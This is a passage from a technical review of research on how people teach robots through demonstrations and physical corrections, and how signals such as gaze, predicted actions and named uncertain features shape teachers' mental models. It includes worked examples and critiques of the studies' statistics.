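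Teachers can get guidance without seeing any of the robot's rollouts. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), novices received a score, derived from machine teaching, for the quality of their teaching. With this guidance, they produced high-quality demonstrations from which the robot learned well. A teacher can learn from a score that a demonstration is poor without learning what the robot can't yet do.

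### When all the teaching comes before the learning

Teachers have the least information when the robot starts learning only after they have finished teaching. *Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of teaching with sessions in which the robot learned as it was taught and asked for particular demonstrations. According to a review by Dallas and colleagues, people who gave all their demonstrations in advance produced more redundant and lower-quality ones, took longer, and reported a higher mental workload.

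Dallas and colleagues attribute the redundancy to teachers having no way to tell what the robot knew. However, the robots that learned during the session also chose which demonstrations to ask for, which would reduce repetition even if the teachers' beliefs stayed the same. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from teachers having a better mental model of the robot.

A robot can influence its teacher even before it has learned anything. In *Shaping Imbalance into Balance* (Hou and colleagues, 2023), the robot learned only after the session. It stayed in place between demonstrations in one condition and moved to a new position each time in the other. Dallas and colleagues report that the people who taught the moving robot perceived more variety in their demonstrations and considered variety more important. Their demonstrations were in fact more varied, and the robot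 performed better.

The robot had not learned anything yet, so the new positions gave these teachers no information about its learning. The positions made it harder to repeat the same demonstration and may have suggested that different starting points mattered. The teachers' beliefs about good teaching changed along with their demonstrations, so it is unclear whether the demonstrations would have changed without the change in belief.

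Later work has focused on robots that learn while people are still teaching. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) examines how a robot's requests affect people's teaching. Its user study excludes methods that collect every demonstration in advance. With those methods, the person has stopped teaching before the robot can offer any guidance.

### Poor choices or wrong beliefs

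A teacher may give a redundant demonstration because they misjudge what the robot has learned or because they choose examples poorly. Experiments on robot teaching rarely separate these explanations, because they record what people demonstrate but not what they believe. Research on how people teach each other has separated them. In *When Naïve Pedagogy Breaks Down* (2023), Aboody and colleagues found that adults chose informative examples for the learner they had in mind, but were wrong about what real learners thought. The adults assumed that a beginner would mainly consider explanations close to the correct one. When learners were given these assumed starting beliefs, they learned significantly more from the same examples.

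The maze experiment fits this account, since people taught much better once they could see the robot's failures, and rules for choosing demonstrations added little. It fits only indirectly, though, because a robot's starting assumptions can be much stranger than another adult's, and moving a robot arm accurately is difficult even for someone who has chosen the right thing to show.

### One push changes several features

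The robot may also learn more from a physical correction than the teacher intended. Suppose the robot in the cup task carries the cup too high but correctly keeps it upright. The teacher pushes the arm down, and the wrist turns slightly under their hand. If the push lowers the path's total for height by 0.30 and its total for uprightness by 0.12 (invented numbers), the update rule from the first section, with a step size of 1, lowers the weights on height and uprightness by the same amounts. The teacher wanted the robot to put less weight on height, but it now also gives less priority to keeping the coffee from spilling.

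After the push, even a teacher who had correctly understood what the robot knew is mistaken about it. They believe they have taught it about height and see no reason to return to the cup's tilt. Their careless movement has created a mental-model discrepancy that may later lead to a missing correction.

Losey and colleagues call this rule all-at-once learning and compare it with one-at-a-time learning, in which the robot assumes that the person means to change only one feature at any moment. To work out which one, the robot considers how the feature totals of its best path would shift if only the weight on feature i changed. If J_i is this shift and ΔΦ is the change that the push actually produced, the robot models the push as

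p(ΔΦ | the person means feature i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

So the more closely a push matches the change that a new weight on feature i would cause, the more likely it is to be about that feature. Computing J_i takes too long while someone is holding the arm, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. Under this assumption, the robot finds the feature that the push changed most, with all features scaled to be equally sensitive, and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, it lowers the weight on height by 0.30 and leaves the weight on uprightness unchanged.

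The robot chooses which feature to learn from at every time step, so a person can correct height and then tilt within one motion. But it can still choose the wrong feature. If the wrist had turned further, uprightness would have changed the most, and the robot would have learned only that the cup may tilt.

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules with simulated people who wanted the cup closer to the table and didn't care how close it came to them. When these people corrected the robot perfectly, both rules gave the same result. When they also tended to pull the cup towards their body by accident, the all-at-once robot learned that distance from the person mattered, and they had to undo this. They corrected the all-at-once robot in 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot.

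Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm as it used each rule, in one task where only the height was wrong and another where the height and the cup's angle were wrong. Losey and colleagues told them which features the robot could learn and which rule it was using. This should have prevented mistaken beliefs about both, leaving mainly the difficulty of pushing an arm precisely.

Even so, people taught the all-at-once robot wrong things. With one-at-a-time learning, both weights moved away from their correct values significantly less often in every task. In the task where both features were wrong, one-at-a-time learning also produced final weights closer to the correct ones. The all-at-once robot's estimate got worse partway through this task, before people corrected their own mistakes.

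When only the height was wrong, one-at-a-time learning protected the cup's angle, which had been right from the start, but the robot learned the height less accurately than with the all-at-once rule. This may be because the robot discards the information about height whenever a push changes the angle more than the height.

In the questionnaire, participants reported less need to undo corrections with the one-at-a-time robot, and they thought it was better at changing what they meant to change. They did not feel significantly more successful or find mistakes significantly easier to undo. The force they applied and the time they spent holding the arm did not differ significantly either. With twelve participants, nearly all from technical backgrounds, the study is too small to rule out modest savings in effort.

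The questionnaire asked whether people had to reteach the robot something it had known well at the start. Such a correction is targeted if it undoes an earlier push that made a weight less accurate, even though it looks redundant to an observer who knows only the initial weights. An experimenter therefore has to compare each correction with the robot's weights at that moment.

### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

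A robot can guess which feature a teacher's push was meant to correct, or the teacher can give a less ambiguous correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets people edit the scene while the robot's motion stays fixed. When someone drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, they may also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. If they move the laptop away from the path instead, those other features stay the same, so only the laptop can explain the correction.

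The FERRET system learns new features from traces. A trace starts where a feature is strong and ends where it is weak. If the feature is closeness to a laptop, the person can start with the robot's arm directly over the laptop and move either one away. Ngui and colleagues built a system for collecting traces in extended reality, where people can rearrange virtual objects and swap an empty cup for a full one.

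The advantage was clearest when a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup, so none of the models that Ngui and colleagues tested could identify which object mattered, and all of them learned to avoid the area around both. When the traces moved only the laptop, one version of FERRET learned something close to the correct feature, using hand-designed measurements of the gripper's position relative to each object. Two versions that learned these relations instead avoided too wide an area, and an older method that accepts only limited information about the scene could not connect the feature to the laptop.

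Scene edits can help even if the teacher's belief about the robot doesn't change. In the earlier example, where the laptop stands in front of its owner, a teacher who corrects the robot by moving the laptop shows it which of the two to avoid, even if the teacher didn't know this was unclear. But the teacher still has to notice that something is wrong. If they believe the robot already avoids laptops, they will neither move the laptop nor push the arm.

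The teacher's beliefs also matter when a preference depends on circumstances. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues supplied equal numbers of traces with open and closed cups, and marked the closed-cup traces as showing no preference. The two versions of FERRET that infer relations themselves then made almost no error with the closed cup. Ngui and colleagues suggest that these versions may be better at learning preferences that depend on an object's attributes. A teacher who assumes that the robot understands the danger of spilling might never think to demonstrate with a closed cup.

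So far, the evidence comes only from traces that Ngui and colleagues made themselves. They plan a user study to find out when people naturally choose to correct the scene instead of the robot.

### When people step in and when they hold back

People who supervise a working robot teach it by deciding when to step in, and many learning methods treat no correction as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three assumptions behind such methods: that people step in only when the robot is clearly departing from the task, that they can tell when a correction is needed, and that they trade precision against physical effort.

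Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place a coloured shape in the hole of the same colour. Half of them supervised a competent robot, which headed for the right hole in 75% of attempts, and the other half supervised one that did so in only 25%. Half of the planned failures would have ended in a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest would have missed the holes.

The researchers also varied how the robot moved. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the direction of the target so that an observer could recognise it early, and illegible motion first headed towards other holes. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan. Its successes and failures were therefore their main evidence of what it could do.

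When the robot's motion was legible or predictable, people corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and let it go further. With legible motion, people first corrected the competent robot after 13.6 seconds on average, with 16% of its path left, and the incompetent one after 14.8 seconds, with 4% left. The competent robot also appeared to be less far off target when they stepped in.

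Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. They proposed this explanation after seeing their results and did not test it directly. They also analyzed the timing of corrections as if each correction were independent, although many came from the same person, which may make the differences look more certain than they are.

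The paper reports these error rates:

| Measure, as the paper labels it | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed corrections that people withheld | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Unneeded corrections that people gave | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Uncorrected attempts that were heading for failure | 7.1% | 4.1% |

On these figures, people withheld needed corrections more often from the incompetent robot and gave unneeded ones more often to the competent robot. Both results contradict what Wang and colleagues expected. People varied widely in how often they gave unneeded corrections, so a few very active supervisors may account for much of the difference between the robots in those corrections.

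However, the first and third rows of the table are inconsistent. The 30 people with the incompetent robot saw 1,440 attempts heading for failure and 480 heading for success. If they withheld 11.3% of the needed corrections, they left about 160 failures uncorrected, along with about 470 successes. Failures would then make up roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts, but the paper reports 4.1%. Swapping the two rows makes the numbers agree almost exactly. People would then have left about 59 failures uncorrected, which is 11% of all uncorrected attempts. The swap also makes the rates for the competent robot agree and brings the totals closer to the number of corrections the paper lists.

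If the labels are the wrong way round, people withheld needed corrections more often from the competent robot (7.1% against 4.1%), as Wang and colleagues originally predicted. That difference was no longer significant once the researchers excluded each person's first four attempts, so it may reflect the time people needed to learn how good the robot was. The finding about unneeded corrections doesn't depend on whether the labels were swapped.

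The labels also affect how a robot should interpret silence. Wang and colleagues advise designers to be more careful about treating silence as approval when the robot is competent. With the rows swapped, silence is less reliable for the incompetent robot, where 11% of uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 3% for the competent one. The incompetent robot failed so much more often that this would be true even though people missed a smaller share of its failures.

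People who pushed harder tended to place the shape slightly more accurately. The correlation between effort and precision was at most 0.18 in any condition, and close to zero for the incompetent robot with legible motion. A robot therefore can't use the force of a correction as a reliable sign of its precision.

Legible motion had no significant effect on how often people withheld needed corrections or gave unneeded ones. With only ten people in each combination of competence and motion, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. Legible motion also shows only where the robot is going on this attempt, so a supervisor who sees it heading for the correct hole still can't tell whether it has learned to match colours or will choose the wrong hole next time.

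## Robots that show what they expect the teacher to do next

Rollouts show teachers what a robot can do, but they interrupt the teaching and, as in Sena and Howard's plant task, can leave little time to demonstrate. During the lesson, a robot can instead signal what it has learned, for example by looking at the object it is about to pick up or at the place where it expects the teacher to put one.

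### A learner that looks before it acts

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) studied such signs in a computer game in which people taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It kept a score for each action in each situation, and the scores rose or fell with the rewards the player gave.

In a first round with 18 players, many used rewards to steer Sophie's next move as well as to judge its last one. Fifteen rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, and Thomaz interpreted this as a hint that Sophie should pick it up. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, players also changed how they gave rewards as they refined their mental models of Sophie. Thomaz then gave players a separate way to guide Sophie, by clicking on the object it should deal with next.

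Just before each action, Sophie picked out every action whose score was close to the best one and looked for a second at the object each involved. It glanced at one object if one action was clearly best, and looked from one object to the next if several were about equally good. This showed the player which actions Sophie might take and how uncertain it was.

More than 75 people played this version online. Thomaz compared players who could guide a Sophie that used gaze with players who could guide one that didn't, and the test statistics imply that these two groups had 53 members between them. The figures are the average share of each player's guidance:

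| Actions Sophie was considering | With gaze | Without gaze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three or fewer | 79% | 85% |
| Three or more | 48% | 36% |

Moments when Sophie had exactly three options count in both rows, so each column adds up to more than 100%. When Sophie used gaze, players gave 21% of their guidance when it had more than three options and 52% when it had fewer than three. Without gaze, the shares were 15% and 64%. Players who saw the gaze therefore gave a larger share of their guidance when Sophie was undecided.

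Part of this shift may have come from timing. With gaze, each extra option added a second to Sophie's pause, so players had more time to step in when Sophie was most uncertain. Without gaze, the pause always had the same length. Thomaz also used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. On a two-tailed test, the increase at high uncertainty would have a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The comparison covers only when people gave guidance, so it doesn't show that the gaze made Sophie learn faster.

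Thomaz ran another experiment with Leonardo, a physical robot with an expressive face. People taught it the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. In nine of the sessions Thomaz analysed, Leonardo followed people's pointing with its eyes, nodded, and shrugged when it had not understood. In the other nine, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to press or point to a button.

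People who saw the signals finished in 105 seconds on average, compared with 176 for those who didn't, though with so few sessions the difference was not quite significant. The signals seem to have helped most when something went wrong. Sessions with at least two errors averaged 112 seconds with the signals and 293 without. If Leonardo's eyes stayed on the red button when someone wanted to name the blue one, the person could quickly point to the red button and name that instead. People who didn't see the signals kept testing the robot, asking it to point to a particular button 6.9 times on average, compared with 1.4 for those who did. Thomaz concludes from the videos that the signals gave people a better mental model, but the experiment did not measure their beliefs directly.

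### How the robot works out its prediction

Sophie could show its next move because it was the one acting. When a robot learns from demonstrations, the teacher acts and the robot watches, so the robot has no next move to show. Huang and colleagues, inspired by a 2008 article by Thomaz and her supervisor Cynthia Breazeal, had the robot show what it expected the teacher to do. In their sorting task, the teacher picks up an object, the robot indicates the bin it predicts, and the object then goes into the correct bin. The teacher doesn't have to stop and test the robot, and still decides what to teach next, unlike with a robot that asks questions.

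The robot makes its prediction with the same Boltzmann model that it uses to learn. For each possible action a in the current state s, it works out how likely the teacher would be to take that action under each candidate set of weights, and averages over its belief:

P(a) = Σ p(a | s, θ) b(θ)

where the sum runs over the candidates θ. The action with the highest P(a) is the prediction â. The robot moves or turns its head towards the predicted bin at the speed

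v = v_max · P(â)

so a slower movement means less confidence. (If an action could have several outcomes, the robot would also multiply by the probability of the likeliest one.) With three bins, the favourite always has a probability of at least one third, so the speed ranges from a third of the maximum to the maximum.

In this example with invented numbers, the robot considers only two rules. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the rule that objects belong in the closest bin and 0.2 to the rule that they belong in the bin of the same shape. Whichever rule is correct, the teacher follows it 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two bins at random. The teacher picks up an object that is closest to bin 1 but has the shape of bin 2.

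| Bin | Calculation | P(a) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.05 |

The robot heads for bin 1 at 73% of its top speed. When the teacher puts the object in bin 2 instead, the teacher knows that the robot expected bin 1, and the probability the robot assigns to the shape rule rises from 0.2 to 0.82. If the teacher picks up another object of this kind, the robot heads for the bin that matches its shape at about 75% of its top speed, so the teacher can see that the last example worked.

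### The sorting task and the measure of belief

Huang and colleagues first tested the signal online with 87 people aged 22 to 71. Each taught a virtual learner to sort objects that lay in two rings around three bins. Objects from the inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and those from the outer ring in the bin with the same shape. Teachers clicked on an object to demonstrate it, and the program moved it to the correct bin. This prevented slips of the hand and mistakes about the rules, so teachers could differ only in which examples they chose and when they stopped. Huang and colleagues asked them to use as few examples as possible while making sure the learner learned the rules.

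When the signal was on, the learner's avatar moved towards the bin where it expected the object to go and stated its guess. Once the object was in its proper place, the learner said whether the guess had been wrong. People therefore had little reason to misread the signal.

Huang and colleagues randomly assigned people to teach different kinds of learner. One started with a uniform prior, which gave equal probability to 1,024 candidate sets of weights. Another had a biased prior that strongly favoured putting every object in the closest bin, which is right for the inner ring but wrong for the outer one. A learner with a missing feature could not represent shape, so it could never learn the outer-ring rule. Everyone taught once without the signal and then once with it.

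At the end, people rated how strongly they agreed that the learner had correctly learned each rule. Huang and colleagues calculated the mental-model discrepancy for each rule as this rating minus the learner's performance on the objects that the rule covered.

This measure compares two slightly different things. Performance is the average probability that the learner gives to the correct bin, whereas people rated whether the learner had learned the rule. A learner that always gives the correct bin a probability of 0.7 also always guesses right. A teacher who rates it at 1 then has a discrepancy of +0.3, even though they could correctly predict all its guesses. The absolute size of the discrepancy is therefore harder to interpret than how it changes between two sessions with the same kind of learner.

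### Better beliefs and better results came apart

The signal had different effects on the three learners:

| Learner | Discrepancy | Share of outer-ring examples | Number of examples | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform prior | fell for both rules | no clear change | no clear change | no change |
| Biased prior | no clear change | rose | no clear change | rose |
| Missing feature | fell for the outer-ring rule | rose | rose | fell |

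When the learner started with a uniform prior, the signal corrected people's beliefs but did not make their teaching more effective. They became more confident that the learner had learned both rules, and since its performance hadn't changed, they had evidently been underestimating it before. The learner had no strong wrong belief to overcome, so an ordinary mixture of examples may have been enough to teach it. People could still have saved effort by stopping sooner once they knew it had learned the rules, but they did not use significantly fewer examples.

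The biased learner already sorted inner-ring objects correctly, so another example from that ring was almost redundant. An outer-ring example whose closest bin had the wrong shape could show the learner its mistake. With the signal, people could see the learner heading for the wrong bin, and they demonstrated more outer-ring objects. The learner's performance improved, as it had in the simulations with ideal teachers.

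Yet this was the only group in which Huang and colleagues did not find a significant drop in the discrepancy. They note that the signal reduced the discrepancy where it had been high without the signal, so people who taught the biased learner may already have judged it fairly well by the end of the first session. A rating taken at the end is also a poor measure of what a teacher believed halfway through, when they were choosing the examples that mattered.

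When the learner lacked the shape feature, people with the signal saw it repeatedly guess wrong on the outer ring. They responded sensibly by showing it more outer-ring objects, and they used significantly more examples overall. Huang and colleagues describe them as persisting until they realised that the learner couldn't learn the rule. By the end, they had a much more accurate view of what the learner could do, but it performed worse than the one they had taught without the signal.

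Bayes' rule suggests why the extra examples did harm. A learner that cannot represent shape has to explain every example using the features it has. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the teacher caring about closeness and cannot treat the two rings separately. Suppose also that it assumes a teacher who cares about closeness would choose a particular farther bin 5% of the time, and a teacher who doesn't would choose that bin a third of the time. One outer-ring object placed in a farther bin lowers the 90% to 57%, and a second lowers it to 17%. The teacher has then damaged the inner-ring rule while trying to teach the outer-ring one. The damage to the real learner would depend on its other features, but any learner without a shape feature can make this kind of error when the examples depend on shape.

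The accurate belief came too late to help the learner in that session, and it discouraged the teachers. When the learner lacked the shape feature, people who had taught it with the signal were significantly less happy to teach it again.

With every kind of learner, people said it was much easier to tell what the learner did not understand. But they did not find it significantly easier to choose informative examples or to know when to stop, although those who taught the biased learner had chosen better examples.

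The evidence that performance changed is also weaker than the very small p-values make it look. Eighty-seven people each taught twice, which gives 174 final scores, but the degrees of freedom reported for this test correspond to more than 1,900 data points. The analysis probably counted each step of a session as a separate result. Successive steps taught by the same person are closely related, so treating them as independent would make the differences look more certain than they are.

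### Showing confidence adds little

Some people in the online study taught a learner that moved towards the predicted bin at a constant speed, whatever its confidence. Compared with people who saw the speed vary, they did not differ significantly in which examples they chose, how many they gave, or how well the learner performed at the end. But they tended to overestimate how well it had learned the outer-ring rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that people interpreted the constant speed as a sign of constant confidence.

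People preferred the learner that moved at a constant speed, although it left them with a less accurate view of the learner. They found it easier to know when to stop teaching this learner and were happier to teach it again. Huang and colleagues think its signal may have been easier to reason about.

An earlier experiment gives another reason to be careful about displaying uncertainty. In 2013, Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, asked 51 people to train a program to play Tetris by pressing one key to reward a move and another to punish it. Some people saw only the game, while others also saw a bar chart of either the program's uncertainty about each move or how well it had played so far. Both charts led people to train for longer and give more feedback, and the uncertainty chart produced the most feedback. But compared with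 showing no chart, showing the program's performance led it to play better, while showing its uncertainty led it to play worse.

Li and colleagues explain this with a maxim from research on organisations, "you get what you measure". People who saw the program's uncertainty worked on reducing it and paid less attention to whether the program was learning to play well. The program calculated its uncertainty as a weighted average of how much the current situation differed from the three most similar ones in which it had received feedback. This made uncertainty easy to reduce, because any feedback in a similar situation shortened the bars, even a reward for a bad move.

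The bars also showed how unsure the program was, but not what it had got wrong. A robot that heads for the wrong bin reveals a specific error, so the teacher can choose the next example to correct it. Sophie's gaze similarly gave the teacher specific information, because it showed which objects Sophie was considering as well as how uncertain Sophie was.

### When people misread the robot's gaze

Huang and colleagues repeated the task in person with a PR2, a research robot with two arms and a movable head. Seventeen students picked up real objects, showed them to the robot, and placed them in the bins. The robot always started with the bias towards the closest bin, because the signal had helped most with that learner. It gave the signal only by turning its head towards the predicted bin. Huang and colleagues did not explain the signal, because they wanted to see whether people would understand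 it naturally.

Nine of the 17 realised the gaze had to do with what the robot believed about the sorting rule. The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or acknowledging the example, since a glance at the bin directly in front of it resembles a nod.

The robot's bias may have encouraged the first of these misunderstandings. A robot that expects every object to go into the closest bin looks towards where the teacher has just picked the object up. For an inner-ring object, the closest bin is also the correct one, so nothing contradicts the idea that the robot is simply watching. The gaze becomes obviously odd only when the teacher picks up an outer-ring object and the robot looks at the wrong bin.

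Among the nine who understood the gaze, the discrepancy for the inner-ring rule fell. They recognised that the robot had already learned this rule and gave a larger share of their examples from the outer ring, and the robot performed better at the end. This fits the expectation that teachers with more accurate beliefs will replace redundant corrections with targeted ones. However, neither their discrepancy for the outer-ring rule nor the number of examples they used fell significantly.

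The eight who misread the gaze showed none of these improvements, but they felt it was easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching it in the session with gaze. Unlike the nine who understood the gaze, they were not significantly happier to teach the robot again.

Almost nobody noticed that the robot turned its head at different speeds. Together with the online results, this suggests that people got most of their information from the predicted bin and very little from the robot's confidence.

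### The fixed order and the small sample

In both studies, everyone taught first without the signal and then with it. Huang and colleagues chose this order because the signal teaches people how the robot learns, which could have affected how they taught in a later session without it. In a first session without the signal, people get no information about what the robot has learned. But they can also get better at choosing examples simply by doing the task a second time. In the online study, the researchers tried to limit this with a practice task and a quiz on the sorting rules.

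Practice alone probably doesn't explain these results. If people had just become better teachers, performance should not have fallen with the missing feature, and the eight people who misread the gaze should also have improved. Practice might still have contributed to the gain with the biased learner, where there was more room for improvement. Measuring that contribution would have required a group that taught twice without the signal.

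The comparison within the in-person study has a further weakness, which is that Huang and colleagues did not control who understood the gaze. The nine who understood it may have been more attentive from the start and might have improved more than the others in any second session. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since someone who happened to pick more outer-ring objects would have seen more wrong predictions and had a better chance of working out what the gaze meant. Telling a random half of the participants what to look for would separate these explanations. Huang and colleagues suggest explaining the gaze to participants in future work, and advise treating the in-person results only as trends because the sample was small and made up of young students.

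### What a predicted action reveals about the weights

A prediction shows the teacher one consequence of the robot's weights in one situation. Suppose the robot has a single estimate with one weight for closeness and one for shape. If it heads for the closest bin when another bin has the right shape, the teacher can conclude that

weight on closeness > weight on shape

provided that each feature is simply 1 when it matches and 0 when it doesn't. A robot with weights of 1 and 0.9 makes this guess, and so does one with weights of 1 and 0. The first needs only a small correction and the second a large one. A robot without a shape feature also makes the same guess, and no example will change it. A teacher can tell these robots apart only by giving more examples and watching whether the guesses improve, which is how people came to spend so long on the learner that couldn't learn.

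How much the teacher finds out also depends on which object they choose. In the earlier example, if the closest bin also matches the object's shape, both rules give that bin a probability of 0.90, so the robot heads for it at 90% of its top speed whatever it believes. A teacher who keeps choosing such objects sees the robot move quickly to the right bin every time, though it may know nothing about shape. The signal can reveal a gap in the robot's knowledge only if the teacher chooses an object that tests for it. This was easy in the sorting task because people knew there were two rules and two rings.

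The prediction also comes too late to prevent a redundant example, because the teacher has already picked up the object. It can only show that this example was probably unnecessary, in time for the teacher to choose a different object next.

Even a teacher who notices the robot's speed learns less from it than it might seem. A robot may hesitate because it is unsure of the weights, or because two options score almost equally under weights it is sure of. In the same example, a robot that is evenly split between the two rules gives its favourite bin a probability of 0.475 when the rules disagree. A robot that is certain the rule is closeness gives about the same probability to each of two bins that are equally close to the object. Both robots move at just under half their top speed, but only the first has anything to learn about the rules.

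Huang and colleagues expect gaze to convey less in tasks with more possible actions. Their own task was simple, with three bins and no sequence of moves, whereas a robot carrying coffee can take many more paths. If the robot looks to the left of a laptop, the teacher learns that it expects a detour on that side, but not how wide. If the laptop is in front of its owner, the robot looks in the same direction whether it has learned to avoid the laptop or the person, so the teacher can't tell which unless the robot also names the feature. A teacher who sees that look may reasonably but wrongly decide that the robot needs no more corrections about laptops.

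## Robots that name the feature they are unsure about

A robot with a list of named features can tell its teacher in words which one it is unsure about. Merker and colleagues built a method for this, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), and compared it with letting teachers watch a rollout. With ASQ, the robot identifies which feature the demonstrations neglected, asks for new demonstrations that focus on it, and learns from the old and new demonstrations in different ways.

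### Finding the neglected feature

When people attend to a feature, its value tends to vary little between demonstrations. In an invented example, a teacher demonstrates the cup task four times. The cup's tilt barely changes, but the cup's average distance from the laptop is 20, 45, 30 and 60 centimetres. The variance of the distances is 306 square centimetres, so the standard deviation is 17.5 centimetres.

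Whether 306 is high depends on the feature and the layout of the table, so Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators for comparison. For every subset of the features, a simulated demonstrator attends closely to the features in the subset and ignores the rest. They repeatedly draw ten of that demonstrator's paths and record how much each feature varies. Each feature then has two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who attended to it and one for those who ignored it.

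The robot compares every set H of features that the teacher might have neglected. In the cup task there are 16 such sets, including the empty one:

P(H | variances) ∝ P(H) × the product over all features of P(variance of feature i | ignored or attended to, according to H)

The robot picks the most probable set of ignored features. If a variance of 306 is six times as common among simulated demonstrators who ignored the laptop as among those who didn't, observing that variance multiplies the probability of every set that includes the laptop by six, relative to the same set without it.

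Features that don't matter to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table, also vary widely. Merker and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. The robot drops the features judged unnecessary before it checks the variances.

The product assumes that the variances are independent, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. A low variance can also mislead the robot. The researchers mention that one cause of underspecification is training layouts in which a feature hardly changes. But if the laptop always stands in a far corner, its distance may vary little however carelessly the teacher demonstrates, and the robot may wrongly conclude that the teacher was paying attention to that distance.

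### Asking, and learning from the answer

Because a high variance can also reflect indifference, the robot tells the teacher, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that take this into account. With its separate β for every feature, it models each path as

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ Φᵢ)

where Φᵢ is the path's total for feature i. The old and new demonstrations get opposite sets of β values:

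| Demonstrations | β for the named feature | β for the other features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | low | high |
| New | high | low |

The robot looks for the single set of weights θ that best explains all the demonstrations under these assumptions. If the low value were zero, the laptop weight would depend only on the new demonstrations and the other three weights only on the old ones. Merker and colleagues chose the low and high values by testing them on simulated feedback.

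Naming the feature lets the robot tell whether a teacher overlooked it or doesn't care about it. A teacher who doesn't care about the laptop will probably pass it at varying distances again, even after the robot has mentioned it. With a high β, the robot takes this as evidence that the laptop weight is close to zero.

### Results with simulated teachers

In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four features, then up to five new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues scored it by normalised reward, which is the average true reward of the 20 test paths the robot ranked highest, divided by the range of true rewards across all the test paths.

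When the demonstrations neglected a single feature, ASQ recovered the reward better than requests about randomly chosen features did, whichever feature it was. It also did better for all six pairs of neglected features, by varying amounts, and came close to a robot that knew for certain which features to ask about. With four irrelevant objects added, ASQ matched or beat the random requests in every case.

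When the simulated teachers gave a targeted demonstration, they ignored every feature the robot hadn't named. Merker and colleagues consider this conservative, because real people might pay less attention to the other features without ignoring them entirely. But the weighting assumes the same behaviour, so the simulations could not show what happens when a teacher responds differently.

### Twelve teachers and a real arm

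In the user study, 12 participants guided a real Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug. Each person taught under three conditions, and the researchers balanced the order. In the no-guidance condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the rollout condition, it first performed the task according to its current reward estimate. In the named-feature condition, it said which feature it was uncertain about and asked people to focus on that feature.

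Each condition had two tasks, one in which the robot's initial demonstrations had neglected distance from the person and one in which they had neglected distance from the laptop. People gave three demonstrations per task, and the robot combined these with a fixed set of initial ones. Merker and colleagues also asked people what they had emphasised. Their chart doesn't label the combinations directly, but this is the reading that fits their description:

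| | No guidance | Rollout | Named feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in normalised reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Emphasised only the neglected feature | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Emphasised it along with others | 20 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Emphasised only other features | 4 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

Naming the feature led to a significantly better result than showing a rollout or giving no guidance, and a rollout did no better than no guidance (p = 0.966). The improvement was small, about 2% of the range between the worst and best test paths. With a rollout or no guidance, the robot did slightly worse after the new demonstrations than before.

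The rollout also seems to have drawn some people's attention to the wrong feature. In nine of the 24 tasks, people who had seen it emphasised only features that the initial demonstrations had already covered, compared with four when they had seen nothing. People without guidance usually tried to demonstrate several features at once, including the right one.

### How much the weighting contributed

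The conditions also differed in how the robot learned from the demonstrations. The robot used the special weighting only when it had named a feature. In the other two conditions it gave every feature the same β, because it had no basis for assuming which one the teacher had in mind. The difference in reward could therefore have come from better demonstrations, a better way of learning from them, or both.

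Merker and colleagues checked this by changing the weighting while keeping the demonstrations the same. Without the weighting, demonstrations from the named-feature condition lowered normalised reward by 0.017, almost exactly as much as those from the other conditions. When the robot used the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (every p-value was at least 0.183), although the named-feature condition still did slightly better. Twelve people may have been too few to detect a modest difference.

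The study supports the complete method more strongly than the claim that people gave more informative demonstrations. A robot that asks about the laptop can learn more from the reply if it takes its question into account, but an ordinary learner gained nothing when given the same demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues told everyone to make their demonstrations as specific as possible to what the robot didn't understand, which may help explain the ordinary learner's losses. Someone who concentrates on the laptop may let the mug tilt a little, and a learner that assumes the person is equally careful about everything treats this as evidence that tilt matters less.

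The robot can do part of the weighting without asking the teacher anything. Once it has detected that the teacher neglected the laptop in the old demonstrations, it can discount what they imply about the laptop. Only the β values for the new demonstrations rely on the teacher having heard and followed the request. Merker and colleagues switched both parts on or off together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

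### What changed in the demonstrations

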